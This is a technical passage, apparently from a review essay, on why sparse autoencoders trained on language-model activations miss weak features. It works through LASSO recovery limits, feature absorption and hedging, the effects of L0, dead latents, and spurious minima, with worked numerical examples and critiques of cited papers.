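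Other methods can sometimes do better than PCA. According to Feldman and colleagues, no method can find a direction below the threshold if the data are Gaussian and the direction could point anywhere. If the direction has only a few non-zero coordinates, some methods succeed where PCA fails. Autoencoders rely on a different kind of sparsity, in which a feature rarely fires but its direction can involve every coordinate. But a feature that is off most of the time is strongly non-Gaussian, and a nonlinear method could take advantage of that.

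Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026), in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, analyse a case in which a nonlinear autoencoder can learn a direction that PCA misses. Their data contain two special directions. One adds variance, so PCA can find it. The other is rescaled to have the same variance as the noise, so PCA cannot find it with any amount of data. The strengths of the two are uncorrelated but dependent. For instance, the second could be large whenever the first is far from zero, whether positive or negative. An autoencoder with a single ReLU unit can then partly align with both directions, although not for every distribution of the strengths. It does this even though its reconstruction error on new data is higher than that of a linear autoencoder, which misses the second direction.

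This help has limits. Conde Mendes and colleagues find that an efficient algorithm designed for the problem starts to recover the hidden direction at the same number of samples at which PCA starts to find the visible one, because the strengths of the two directions are dependent. If the strengths are independent, they argue, the algorithm fails for any number of samples proportional to the dimension. A weak feature that fires independently of all stronger ones would therefore be much harder to find. It might still be within reach, because 200 million samples in 768 dimensions is about 260,000 per dimension, and the theory does not cover specific finite sizes.

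### Recovering firings when the directions are known

Suppose the autoencoder has already learned every direction correctly and only has to identify which features are active on one input. The activations that exactly minimise the L1 loss are then the LASSO solution, and statisticians have worked out when LASSO identifies the right set of features.

Without noise, there are two conditions. Let A be the matrix whose columns are the directions of the active features, and let **1** be a vector of ones. Every active feature i must satisfy

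mᵢ > λ · [(AᵀA)⁻¹**1**]ᵢ

where mᵢ is its magnitude. If the active features are perpendicular, this is the familiar requirement that a feature be larger than λ. If two active features have cosine similarity c, each must be larger than λ/(1 + c). With λ = 1 and c = −0.5, the threshold is 2, so a feature of magnitude 1.8 disappears when a stronger, partly opposing feature fires with it. With c = 0.5, the threshold is only 0.67, and a feature of 0.8 survives.

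The other condition, irrepresentability, concerns features that are absent. Every inactive feature, with direction f, must satisfy

|fᵀA(AᵀA)⁻¹**1**| ≤ 1

The condition arises from shrinkage. The L1 penalty leaves part of each active feature unexplained, and if an inactive feature's direction overlaps enough with the combined remainder, using it lowers the loss. Suppose an inactive feature has a cosine similarity of 0.15 with each of several perpendicular active features. It stays silent if there are six of them (6 × 0.15 = 0.9), but fires falsely if there are seven (1.05). (An autoencoder's activations cannot be negative, so for an autoencoder only overlaps with a positive total matter.)

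This condition does not depend on λ or the magnitudes, so a smaller penalty or stronger features would not help. Tardivel and Bogdan (2018) tested it in *On the sign recovery by LASSO, thresholded LASSO and thresholded Basis Pursuit*, using 300 random directions in 100 dimensions. The condition held with up to 5 active features, and with more than 10 the LASSO could not recover the correct set. When the condition fails, the LASSO never recovers the exact set if there is no noise, and it recovers the set at most half the time if the noise is symmetric.

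Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, derived the limit for large problems with random directions. In the notation used here, with N features of which k are active, recovery requires about

d > 2k · ln(N − k) + k + 1

For SynthSAEBench's 16,384 features and an average of 34 active ones, the right-hand side is about 695, just below the 768 available dimensions. The limit is 37 per input, and many inputs would exceed it because the number of active features varies. The formula describes very large problems and is only approximate here, but it suggests that an L1 penalty could not reliably identify the active features in this benchmark even if all the true directions were known.

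The LASSO can still select the features that are present when irrepresentability is violated. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) shows that it does so under weaker conditions, though it also selects a moderate number of features that are absent. Deleting the smallest activations afterwards can remove these extra features. This let Tardivel and Bogdan recover up to 25 active features in their example instead of at most 10, but only if all of them were strong enough. With 20 active features, the success rate was close to zero without the deletion step, but it approached 95% with the step as the features grew stronger. Deletion does not help recover weak features, because their activations are about as small as the false ones.

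Noise also sets a minimum size for the features that can be recovered. Wainwright's proof requires λ to be large compared with σ√ln(N − k), because the largest of many noise readings grows at about that rate. For 16,350 inactive features, the largest reading is around 4.4σ, so λ must be at least about that large to prevent all false firings, and features much smaller than λ are lost. Here σ is smaller than in the detector example, because the LASSO accounts for interference between known features. The remaining noise comes from features without latents and anything else the directions do not describe.

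### Shrinkage without a penalty

A standard encoder does not take interference into account in this way. It computes each latent's reading once, without first subtracting what the other active features contribute. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, show that this can shrink or eliminate features even if the loss has no L1 penalty. They analyse an autoencoder that has no biases and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. If its latents point exactly along the true features, the latent for feature i outputs

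max(0, mᵢ + Σⱼ cᵢⱼmⱼ)

where cᵢⱼ is its cosine similarity with each other feature j. They assume that these similarities are zero or negative, as when features point in opposite directions or towards the corners of a regular polygon.

In one example of feature shrinking, two features with magnitudes of 1.0 and 0.8 share a dimension, the first as +1 and the second as −1. A third feature, with a magnitude of 0.5, has its own dimension. The autoencoder returns magnitudes of 0.2, 0 and 0.5, so the third feature now appears to be the strongest.

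In one example of feature vanishing, three features with magnitudes of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 point in directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. The reading along each feature's direction is its own magnitude minus half the sum of the other two, which gives 0.3, 0 and −0.3. After the ReLU, only the strongest feature remains, at less than half its true magnitude.

The encoder causes only some of these losses. In the first example, the activation is identical to one in which only the stronger feature fires, at 0.2, so no method could recover the weaker feature from that activation alone. In the second, the three feature directions sum to zero, so 0.3 of each feature cancels before the activation reaches the autoencoder. Superposition therefore removes the weakest feature entirely, leaving an activation equivalent to the first feature at 0.4 and the second at 0.2. A method that considered both features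 together could recover that combination, but the single-pass encoder returns 0.3 and 0, missing the second feature.

Cui and colleagues conclude from this analysis that autoencoders generally fail to recover the true features unless firings are extremely sparse. If at most one feature fires at a time, there is no interference, and latents along the true features reproduce every activation exactly. Real activations are probably far from this limit. In SynthSAEBench, each feature fires only about 0.2% of the time on average, but with 16,384 features, an average of 34 are active at once.

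Their more general claim, that latents along the true features always minimise the loss for these geometries, does not hold as stated. The proof shows only that the reconstruction errors average to zero, which is not enough to establish a minimum. The three features in a plane are a counterexample. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right reconstruct every point in the plane perfectly, whereas latents along the true features leave an error whenever interference changes the readings. Theorem 1 allows extra latents, so it should cover this case. Without a sparsity constraint, the four latents have the lower loss even though they match none of the features. The examples still correctly describe the output of an encoder aligned with the features, but they do not show that training would produce such an encoder.

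Cui and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data with 200 features in 20 dimensions, using an autoencoder with 200 latents. As they made firings rarer, the average number of true features that activated the same latent fell, as the theory predicts. However, at most 40 directions in 20 dimensions can avoid positive overlap with one another. The assumption about negative interference therefore cannot hold in this experiment unless the network leaves at least 160 features unrepresented. All the features also had the same firing rate and the same distribution of magnitudes, so the experiment tests how sparsity affects recovery in general, not whether weak features fare worse than strong ones. (They also propose a reweighted loss as a remedy.)

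Even a correct account of the optimum might not describe trained autoencoders. With two features, the exact optimum of the sparse-coding objective merges them if one fires only when the other does. Plascencia looked for such merging in 200 synthetic training runs and found none.

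## How stronger features absorb a weak one

The noise calculations treated other features as firing independently of the weak one, but concepts often occur together. For example, every text about poodles is also about dogs. If a weak feature usually fires alongside a particular stronger one, a single latent can represent both, and this often gives a lower training loss than using a separate latent for each.

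### Four ways to represent two features

In this example, a background feature has magnitude B = 10 and a perpendicular weak feature has magnitude s = 1.5. The weak feature fires on half of the background feature's firings and never without it. There is no noise, and λ = 1. The background feature alone adds λB − ½λ² = 9.5 to the loss each time it fires, by the earlier soft-thresholding formula. The table shows how much the weak feature adds to this loss, averaged over the background feature's firings, and how strongly the weak feature appears in the reconstruction.

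| Solution | Added loss | Weak feature as reconstructed, when present | When absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Weak feature dropped | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| One latent tilted towards the average | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| "Background alone" and "background plus weak" | 0.06 | 1.35 | 0 |

If the two features have separate latents, the weak one adds λs − ½λ² = 1 to the loss each time it fires, or 0.50 on average. Leaving it out adds ½s² = 1.125 each time, or 0.56 on average. A single latent that points along the average activation, (10, 0.75), gives a lower loss than either option. It adds a little under half of the weak feature to every reconstruction, which is too little when the feature is present and too much when it is absent.

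The best solution has two latents that both point mostly along the background feature. One fires when the background feature is alone. The other fires when both features are present and points along their sum, which has length √(10² + 1.5²) ≈ 10.11. The penalty on this joint latent depends on the length of the sum, whereas the penalty on separate latents depends on the two magnitudes added together, and

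√(B² + s²) < B + s

Here, the left side is 10.11 and the right side is 11.5. When s is much smaller than B, the sum is only about s²/(2B) longer than the background feature, so including the weak feature this way adds little to the penalty.

No set of unit-length decoder columns, however large, gives a lower loss on these inputs. The activations must add up to at least the length of the reconstruction, so an input of length r > λ adds at least λr − ½λ² to the loss. The pair reaches this minimum both when the background feature fires alone and when the two features fire together.

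A joint latent can preserve a feature that is too weak to activate a latent of its own. With λ = 1, a feature of magnitude 0.8 would never activate a separate latent, but a joint latent would reconstruct it at about 0.72.

The weak concept still has no latent of its own. The joint latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the background feature and only 0.15 with the weak one, so any test based on cosine similarity would count the weak feature as missing. Using this latent to add one unit of the weak concept to the model's activations would also add nearly seven units of the background concept. But the joint latent fires exactly when the weak feature does. The other latent's direction matches the background feature exactly, but it misses half of that feature's firings.

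This solution requires a weak feature that is small but has little noise. To switch off when the weak feature is present, the "background alone" latent has to subtract at least six times the reading along the weak direction (10 − 1 − 6 × 1.5 = 0), which multiplies any noise in the reading by the same factor. The solution also doesn't extend easily to many weak features. If ten of them fired independently on top of the same background feature, giving each combination its own latent would take 1,024 latents.

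### When the weak feature also fires alone

If the weak feature sometimes fires without the background feature, the joint latent doesn't help on those inputs, because its decoder direction overlaps with the weak feature by only 1.5 × 0.15 ≈ 0.22, which is below λ. The autoencoder then misses the feature completely and the loss is 1.125, whereas a separate latent would reduce it to 1.

That improvement is small, so with only two latents available, the pair has a lower loss than separate latents until the weak feature fires alone about seven times as often as it fires with the background feature. For a feature of magnitude 3, the losses are equal at about one solo firing per joint firing. A weaker feature has to fire alone more often before a separate latent lowers the loss.

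With a third latent, the autoencoder can have one latent for the background feature alone, one for the weak feature alone and one for both together. The weak feature's latent then points in exactly the right direction but doesn't fire when the background feature is active. If half of the weak feature's firings occur without the background feature, this latent's recall is 50%. Someone who checked only its decoder direction, or the inputs where it fires, would not notice the missed firings.

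The weak feature can also be the more general of the two. Suppose the strong feature never fires without the weak one, but the weak one often fires alone. The autoencoder then minimizes its loss with one latent for the weak feature alone and another for the two features together. The weak feature keeps its own latent, but that latent does not fire when the strong feature is present.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a more general condition. It finds that dictionary learning tends to keep features separate if turning one off doesn't change the range of values the others can take. Independent sparse features meet this condition. A weak feature that fires only alongside the background feature fails it, because turning the background feature off forces the weak one to zero.

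### Absorption in toy models

Researchers call this pattern feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term and first reproduced the pattern in a very small setting, with four perpendicular features of magnitude 1 in 50 dimensions and an autoencoder with four latents and an L1 penalty. One feature, the parent, fired on 25% of inputs and the others on 5%. When all four fired independently, the autoencoder learned each one perfectly.

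They then made one of the rarer features, the child, fire only when the parent did, without changing how often it fired. The child's latent now output the sum of the parent and child features, and the parent's latent fired only when the child was absent. The two independent features were unaffected. All the features had the same magnitude, so absorption does not require a large difference in strength.

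Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss. They move a share δ of the parent's direction into the child's decoder column and reduce the parent latent's activation by the same share when the child is present. Reconstruction stays perfect for every δ, but when both features are present, the sum of activations falls steadily from 2 to 1 as δ increases.

Shi and colleagues point out that this argument covers only one family of solutions, for features of equal magnitude, and that it lets the decoder columns grow longer. It therefore does not show that absorption gives the lowest possible loss. Longer columns account for part of the reduction in the sum. With columns of length one, the sum still falls at every step, but from 2 to √2 ≈ 1.41 instead of 1. The lower bound from the example above applies to solutions outside this family too, but only for two perpendicular features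 that always fire with fixed magnitudes while nothing else is active.

When the parent's magnitude varied, Chanin and colleagues found partial absorption. The activations of the two latents were as follows.

| Parent's magnitude | Child's magnitude | Child's latent | Parent's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 0 |

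These numbers would be explained if the child's latent also reconstructs part of the parent. If the decoder columns have length one, an activation of 1.27 that reproduces the child at full strength also adds about 0.78 of the parent. The parent's latent then only has to supply the rest, which is 0.22 for a parent of magnitude 1 and nothing for one of magnitude 0.75. A detector based on the parent's latent would therefore miss some firings and badly underestimate others.

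Absorption also weakened, but did not disappear, when 5% of the child's firings happened without the parent. On joint firings, the parent's latent had an activation of 0.67 instead of 1. When the child fired alone, its latent had an activation of 0.95, which implies that the reconstruction included about 0.29 of the absent parent. So a few solo firings don't guarantee a clean separation, even though they satisfy the condition on ranges. In a later toy experiment, some of the same researchers made the L1 penalty four times as large, and the parent's latent again shut off completely on joint firings.

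Those later experiments also tested tied weights, where each latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. Tying the weights eliminated absorption in the four-feature setting. In the main example, the "background plus weak" direction reads 9.9 when the background feature fires alone and 10.1 when both fire, so a latent with tied weights cannot fire in one case and stay off in the other. An ordinary encoder can separate the two cases because it can read along a different direction from the one the decoder writes. But tied weights did not solve the problem in every toy setting, and something similar to absorption still appeared in tests on a language model.

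### Absorption in a language model

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real activations using a spelling task. They prompted Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, for the first letter of a word and trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict that letter from the activations. They then searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for that model, for latents that also identified the first letter. None of the autoencoders had latents that matched the probes' accuracy.

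In one case that closely resembles the example, the general but weaker feature is the spelling, and the strong background is the identity of the word. A latent that appeared to mean "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on the word "short". Another latent, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

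They then checked whether the model used this small component. Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S. After they removed the probe's direction from that latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. Shi and colleagues accept this as support for absorption, but only for one latent in one autoencoder.

To measure absorption more widely, Chanin and colleagues counted a word as a case of absorption if the probe classified it correctly, the main latents missed it, and one other latent both overlapped with the probe's direction and had by far the largest effect on the spelling. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. According to Shi and colleagues, the average rate reached about 0.35 and rose with the number of latents and with sparsity. Chanin and colleagues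 also found absorption in autoencoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, including TopK autoencoders for the Llama model.

The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it doesn't count cases where several latents share the missing direction or where the main latent fires weakly. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by later layers the model has moved the spelling information to another token.

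Shi and colleagues raise the further problem that a language model may itself merge features that tend to occur together. In that case, an autoencoder that merges them describes the model correctly, even though it does not match a human's list of separate concepts. The spelling experiments show that the "starts with S" direction is present in the activation for "short" and affects the output, but not that the model stores it separately from the word.

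### Mixing without an L1 penalty

Both the L1 penalty and the reconstruction loss can cause mixing. If the autoencoder has only one latent for two correlated features, reconstruction alone favours a compromise between them. In the main example, even with λ = 0, the single tilted latent would leave a squared-error loss of 0.28, compared with 0.56 for the latent that ignores the weak feature.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this hedging. They find that an autoencoder with fewer latents than there are features merges parts of correlated features, and that the problem gets worse as the autoencoder gets narrower. They think both conditions almost certainly hold for language models and suspect that hedging is one of the main reasons why latents do worse than supervised classifiers. (They propose a variant of Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn nested sets of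 latents, as a partial remedy.)

Adding latents therefore reduces hedging but worsens absorption, because it makes room for more specific latents that can absorb general features. A weak feature may become a small component of several stronger features' latents in a narrow autoencoder, while in a wide one it may have its own latent that fails to activate whenever a stronger feature is present.

An autoencoder can also have enough latents but be allowed to use too few of them at once. *Sparse but Wrong* studies this with BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty. In its smallest experiment, five perpendicular features each fired on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average, and one of the five was correlated with the other four. The autoencoder learned all five directions correctly with L0 set to 2, but with L0 set to 1.8 it moved away from the correct solution even when training started there.

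The latents mixed features only when the features' firing was correlated. If the shared feature tended to fire with the others, their latents gained a positive component of it, and if it tended to fire without them, they gained a negative one.

In a larger experiment with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, setting L0 to 5 affected every latent. The resulting autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one with the correct directions had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. Comparing autoencoders by reconstruction at equal sparsity would therefore favour the one with the wrong directions.

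The paper also proves that when too few latents can fire, the true directions are not even a local minimum of the squared error. Suppose that on some inputs the latent for feature i fires, while a weaker feature j is present but its latent does not fire. Turning feature i's latent by a small angle ε towards feature j reduces the squared error on those inputs by about 2εmᵢmⱼ. The error added on other inputs grows only with ε², so a small enough turn always reduces the total. On each of those inputs, the feature absorbed into the other's latent is always the weaker of the two.

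The proof leaves out the offset c and implies that the latent should turn towards any feature it sometimes displaces, even one that fires independently of it or is negatively correlated with it. The experiments found no mixing with independent features and negative mixing with negatively correlated ones. The trained offset probably explains the difference. It already supplies the average of whatever the latents leave out, so another latent helps only if its firing predicts a departure from that average.

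A limit on active latents can also restore the pair of latents from the main example, even with tied weights. If only one latent can fire, TopK keeps the one with the larger reading. When the background feature is alone, the "background alone" latent reads 10 and the joint latent reads 9.9. When both features are present, the readings are 10 and 10.1. TopK therefore keeps the correct latent each time and the reconstruction is perfect, whereas a separate latent for each feature would always lose the weak one.

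A fixed penalty on each active latent has a similar effect, which *HiPACE* (2026) works out for a group of related features. Suppose k of them fire together, and each consists of a shared parent direction plus an individual part of size α. Representing them separately adds kλ to the penalty and leaves no error. A single parent latent adds only λ but leaves an error of kα². The parent latent is therefore cheaper if

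λ > α² · k/(k − 1)

For α = 0.3, the threshold is 0.18 when two of the features fire together and about 0.11 when five do. In this case, the weak part that distinguishes each feature from its relatives disappears. The paper also calls this absorption, although it is the reverse of the spelling example, where the general feature disappeared.

In language models, the evidence that L0 is too low is indirect, because nobody knows how many features are active. *Sparse but Wrong* uses the average overlap between decoder directions as a sign of mixing. In autoencoders with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers built on the latents also worked best around that L0. Most of the public autoencoders the paper surveyed had an L0 below 100. The overlap measure is better at ruling out values that are clearly too low than at finding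 the right one, because in some cases overlap barely changes over a wide range of L0.

### What the loss favours and what training reaches

Training may not find absorption even when absorption has a lower loss. Plascencia tested this on a larger scale, with 256 features in 64 dimensions. The features were grouped into 128 possible parent–child pairs, and in a chosen fraction of the pairs, the child could fire only when its parent did. In the most extreme setting, this rule applied to all 128 pairs.

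The full plan had 165 combinations of this fraction, λ and the number of latents. The 200 runs mentioned earlier cover ten of these combinations under the original protocol, with 20 random starting points each. None of the runs produced a full recovery or a merger. Instead, many poorly aligned latents produced accurate reconstructions, an outcome Plascencia calls a diffuse phase. The table shows the results when half of the pairs were nested.

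| Latents | λ | Median best cosine | Features with a cosine of at least 0.90 (of 256) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.0001 | 0.47 | 2 |
| 256 | 0.0003 | 0.51 | 10 |
| 256 | 0.001 | 0.57 | 15 |
| 256 | 0.003 | 0.73 | 23 |
| 256 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 512 | 0.001 | 0.71 | 34 |

Neither more training nor a different training method changed this outcome. Doubling the number of updates in the best 256-latent setting raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. The original protocol computes each update from the whole data set, which is unusual, so Plascencia also trained 3,300 autoencoders with ordinary small batches across all 165 combinations. Again, there were no full recoveries or mergers, and at most 4.6% of features on average had a closely matching latent of their own.

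Absorption is the best solution for two features in isolation, so these results show that the two-feature theory does not predict what training does when many features share the space. They do not show that training missed the minimum of its own loss. Plascencia leaves open whether the difference comes from the larger number of features, the finite data, the path training took, or the single-pass encoder, which the theory does not include.

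The L1 penalty in the experiment also favored merging features only weakly. λ was at most 0.01, and feature magnitudes ranged from 1 to 2. If every pair is nested, each parent and its child fire together on only one input in 1,024. Merging all 128 pairs perfectly would then reduce the total L1 penalty by about 2% compared with separate latents along the true directions.

Identifying the active features was probably also too hard in some settings. With no nesting, eight features are active on average. By Wainwright's formula, the LASSO would need about 97 dimensions to identify them, even if it already had the right directions, but the data had only 64. With every pair nested, about four features are active and the LASSO would need about 51 dimensions. Recovery still failed there, so the difficulty of the problem can be only part of the explanation.

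The experiment has other limits as evidence about weak features. Nesting a pair also made the child 32 times rarer, so the results cannot separate the effect of nesting from the effect of rarity. The study used a single random set of directions and only the standard L1 design, without the usual techniques for reviving dead latents. All the features had similar magnitudes, so no child was faint compared with its parent. The definition of a merger also excludes any latent whose cosine similarity with one of its features is above 0.90. The joint latent in the main example would not have counted, because its cosine similarity with the background feature is 0.99.

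Plascencia's results are compatible with the absorption that Chanin and colleagues measured in Gemma Scope. Chanin's toy model had four features in 50 dimensions, so the latents had plenty of room to align with the features before absorption could lower the loss. In Plascencia's experiment, most latents never aligned closely with any feature.

Training can also settle on absorption even when a better solution exists. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with four dog breeds, where one latent responds only to border collies and another to the remaining three breeds. It proves that hierarchies of concepts lead to patterns like this at partial minima, where changing the encoder or the decoder alone cannot lower the loss.

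In *Sparse but Wrong*, autoencoders that started with L0 at 20 and moved gradually to the correct value of 11 during training learned the right features. Those that started at 2 still had many mixed latents at the end, even though L0 had reached 11. Once a weak feature's direction has become part of stronger features' latents, raising L0 to the correct value may not separate it again.

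## Why training favours strong and frequent features

A weak feature that fires independently of stronger ones is less likely to be absorbed, but it still competes with them for latents. Real autoencoders probably have fewer latents than there are features, and the loss is lowest when the latents represent the features that reduce it most.

### What a latent is worth

In the earlier calculation for perpendicular features without noise, a latent devoted to one feature lowers the average loss by p·½(s − λ)². With p = 0.1 and λ = 1, the reduction is 0.8 for a feature of magnitude 5 and 0.0125 for one of magnitude 1.5. The weaker feature has 1/11 of the variance, but its latent reduces the loss by only 1/64 as much. If only one latent is left for both, it should go to the stronger feature unless that feature is more than 64 times rarer.

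This comparison gives each feature one latent, but a strong feature can also use a second one. Suppose a concept of magnitude 5 comes in two equally common versions, which differ by adding 1.5 in opposite directions along a perpendicular axis. A single latent along the concept misses the difference, which adds ½ × 1.5² = 1.125 to the loss per firing. Two latents, one for each version, reproduce the difference and increase the penalty by only

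λ(√(5² + 1.5²) − 5) ≈ 0.22

The second latent therefore lowers the loss by about 0.90 per firing, or 0.09 per input if p = 0.1. This is seven times the reduction from the first latent for an independent feature of magnitude 1.5 with the same firing rate. Splitting the concept would lower the loss as much as representing this weak feature even if the versions differed from the average by only 0.56, an angle of about 6 degrees.

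The L1 penalty causes the whole gap, for the same reason that it favours joint latents over separate ones. With λ = 0, either latent would reduce the loss by 0.1125. Limiting the number of active latents also favours splitting the strong feature. But if the strong feature always points in exactly the same direction, a second latent for it does not reduce the loss.

### How gradients depend on strength and frequency

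Gradient descent does not compare whole solutions like this. It follows the local slope of the loss, which also favours strong features. Suppose a latent's decoder direction has cosine similarity q with a feature that is firing alone. If the latent's activation is a, the loss on that input is

½s² − qsa + ½a² + λa

Raising a lowers the loss as long as a is below qs − λ. Averaged over all inputs, the gradient pulls the encoder direction towards the feature with strength

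p·s·(qs − λ − a)

and turns the decoder direction towards it with strength p·s·a·√(1 − q²). The table shows the pull on the encoder when the latent has only just begun to fire (a ≈ 0), with p = 0.1 and λ = 1.

| | s = 5 | s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull if q = 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| Pull if q = 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.015 |
| Smallest q for a positive pull | 0.2 | 0.67 |

At q = 0.8, the strong feature pulls the latent 50 times as hard as the weak one. At q = 0.6, the weak feature pushes the latent away, because the sparsity penalty outweighs the latent's small contribution to reconstruction. Rarity reduces the pull in proportion to p but never reverses it.

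The calculation applies once latents have begun to specialise. At the start of training, the nearest of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.13 with any given feature. That is too low for even the strong feature to attract a latent by itself, so the latents' first movements depend on several features firing together.

Researchers often train autoencoders with Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size. This can let a latent that responds only to a weak feature learn almost as fast as one that responds to a strong feature. But if a latent responds to both, the strong feature still supplies most of the gradient and largely determines which direction the latent learns. The rescaling also does not change whether the gradient pushes a weight up or down.

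### How a latent dies

A latent can be useful early in training and become useless when another latent learns the same feature better. At first, a latent with q = 0.6 to the feature of magnitude 5 can explain 0.6 × 5 = 3 units, well above λ = 1. Then another latent aligns exactly with the feature and fires at 4. Shrinkage leaves 1 unit of the feature unexplained, and the first latent can explain only 0.6 of that unit. This is less than λ, so each time the first latent fires, the gradient reduces its response.

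The same happens at any angle, because what remains of a strong feature has length λ and a misaligned latent can explain only part of it. Unless the latent comes to represent something else, its pre-activation (the value that enters the ReLU) eventually becomes negative on every input. The latent is then dead and receives no gradient. Even if an unrepresented weak feature lies close to the latent's direction, the pull of 0.03 that would have drawn the latent towards that feature is gone. The latent can fire again only if something else changes its input, such as a shift in the shared offset c.

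### Feature starvation

Chaudhry and colleagues call this failure feature starvation and attribute it to overlap between decoder directions. For a fixed set of directions, each input has a set of activations that minimises the L1 loss. When the directions overlap strongly, a small change in the input can change those activations a lot.

Suppose two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and λ = 1. For an input of length 3 along the first direction, the best activations are 2 and 0. For an input of length 3 along the second, they are 0 and 2. The two inputs are only 0.42 apart, compared with 4.24 if the directions were perpendicular, so the encoder has to make the same switch over a tenth of the distance. Chaudhry and colleagues describe the sensitivity with a quantity that scales as

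‖DᵢₙᵀDₐ‖ / μ

Here Dₐ and Dᵢₙ hold the directions of the active and inactive latents, and μ is the smallest eigenvalue of DₐᵀDₐ. For two active latents with cosine similarity c, μ = 1 − c, so the sensitivity grows without limit as c approaches 1.

They argue that a single linear layer followed by a ReLU would need enormous weights to follow such a map. Gradient descent tends to keep weights moderate, so they argue that training instead pushes the pre-activations of the unstable latents below zero. They prove results about the map's stability, but they don't prove this last step. They also call the map discontinuous, but when the best activations are unique, it is continuous, though it can be very steep.

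To test the effect of overlap, they generated data in 256 dimensions from 1,024 directions. Exactly 16 were active on each input, with magnitudes between 1 and 3. Each direction combined an independent part with a part shared by all 1,024. Any two directions were nearly perpendicular when there was no shared part, and had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 when the shared part was largest.

At low overlap, TopK autoencoders had few dead latents. At high overlap, 97.7% of their latents were dead with 16 active per input, and 96.5% were dead with 32 active. If the autoencoder had one latent per direction, 97.7% dead leaves about 24 live latents, 16 of which fired on each input. The adaptive elastic net, which Chaudhry and colleagues propose as a remedy, had no dead latents at low overlap and about 41% dead at high overlap.

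Noise does not explain the collapse, because an encoder that ignored the common direction would face the low-overlap problem again, with everything scaled down to about a third. The part that distinguishes each feature is still present, but its magnitude is only 0.3 to 0.95, and the common component is far larger. By a rough calculation, the common direction carries about 41% of the variance. The TopK autoencoder with 16 active latents explained 47%, little more than a single latent could have. The experiment is therefore relevant to faint signals beside a strong one, even though all the features had the same firing rate and similar magnitudes.

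The TopK result is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism because the theory concerns the L1 penalty, which TopK does not use. For ordinary L1 autoencoders at high overlap, Chaudhry and colleagues describe an unstable choice between dense solutions with heavy shrinkage and degenerate sparse ones. To keep the comparison equal, they trained TopK without the auxiliary loss that normally revives dead latents, so these rates are higher than a typical training run would produce.

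The same applies to Chaudhry and colleagues' results on language models. On Pythia-70m, 2.3% of TopK latents were dead with 16 active per input, and 13.9% were dead with 32. On Llama 3.1 8B, where the autoencoder had 131,072 latents, 80–88% were dead. They accept that part of this may reflect limited training, since about 400 million tokens may be too few to activate very specialised latents.

Some of the live latents were almost copies of each other. The most similar pair had a cosine similarity of 0.99 on Pythia and 1.00 on Llama, as one would expect if splitting strong features reduced the training loss more than representing weak ones. But the 90th percentile of similarity was only 0.31 to 0.44 across these settings, so near-copies seem to have been a minority. On Pythia with 128 active latents, the tenth of latents that fired most often accounted for 86% of all firings. This is harder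 to interpret because concepts in natural text differ greatly in frequency, so even a perfect autoencoder would have some latents that fire far more than others.

### Spurious minima

Training can also stop at a solution where latents are dead or shared although a better one exists. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* analyses the squared error alone, with no L1 penalty and no biases. It assumes that features are so sparse that they usually fire one at a time. The loss is then approximately

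Σᵢ Mᵢ‖fᵢ − D·σ(Wfᵢ)‖²

where σ is the activation function, such as ReLU or TopK. The weight Mᵢ is the probability that feature i fires alone, multiplied by its mean squared magnitude when it fires. For rare, independent features this is close to ps², or their variance.

As long as each latent responds to the same set of features, this loss is convex in the decoder when the encoder is fixed, and convex in the encoder when the decoder is fixed. The paper calls it piecewise biconvex because each change in those sets gives a different pair of convex problems. The loss is not convex in the encoder and decoder together, so training can get stuck at partial minima.

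In the paper's example, two perpendicular features have equal weight and the autoencoder has two latents. One latent fires for both features and writes a vector halfway between them, and the other is dead. The total error is 1, whereas separate latents would reduce it to 0. But changing only the live latent's encoder or only its decoder does not reduce the error, and the dead latent receives no gradient. By the paper's theorem, a partial minimum with positive loss exists for every way an encoder can group features onto shared latents.

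The example depends on equal weights, but the unequal case is more relevant to weak features. Suppose the weights are M₁ and M₂, and training alternates between finding the best decoder for the current encoder and the best encoder for the current decoder. Each round multiplies the ratio of the two features in the latent's direction by M₁/M₂. The latent can settle between the two features only if M₁ = M₂, so the theorem does not hold as stated for perpendicular features of unequal weight.

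If the two features have magnitudes of 5 and 1.5 and fire equally often, the ratio grows by a factor of 11 each round. After two rounds, a latent that started halfway between the features points almost exactly along the strong one. No latent then represents the weak feature, and the dead latent cannot move to represent it. This is also a partial minimum, with an error equal to the weak feature's weight.

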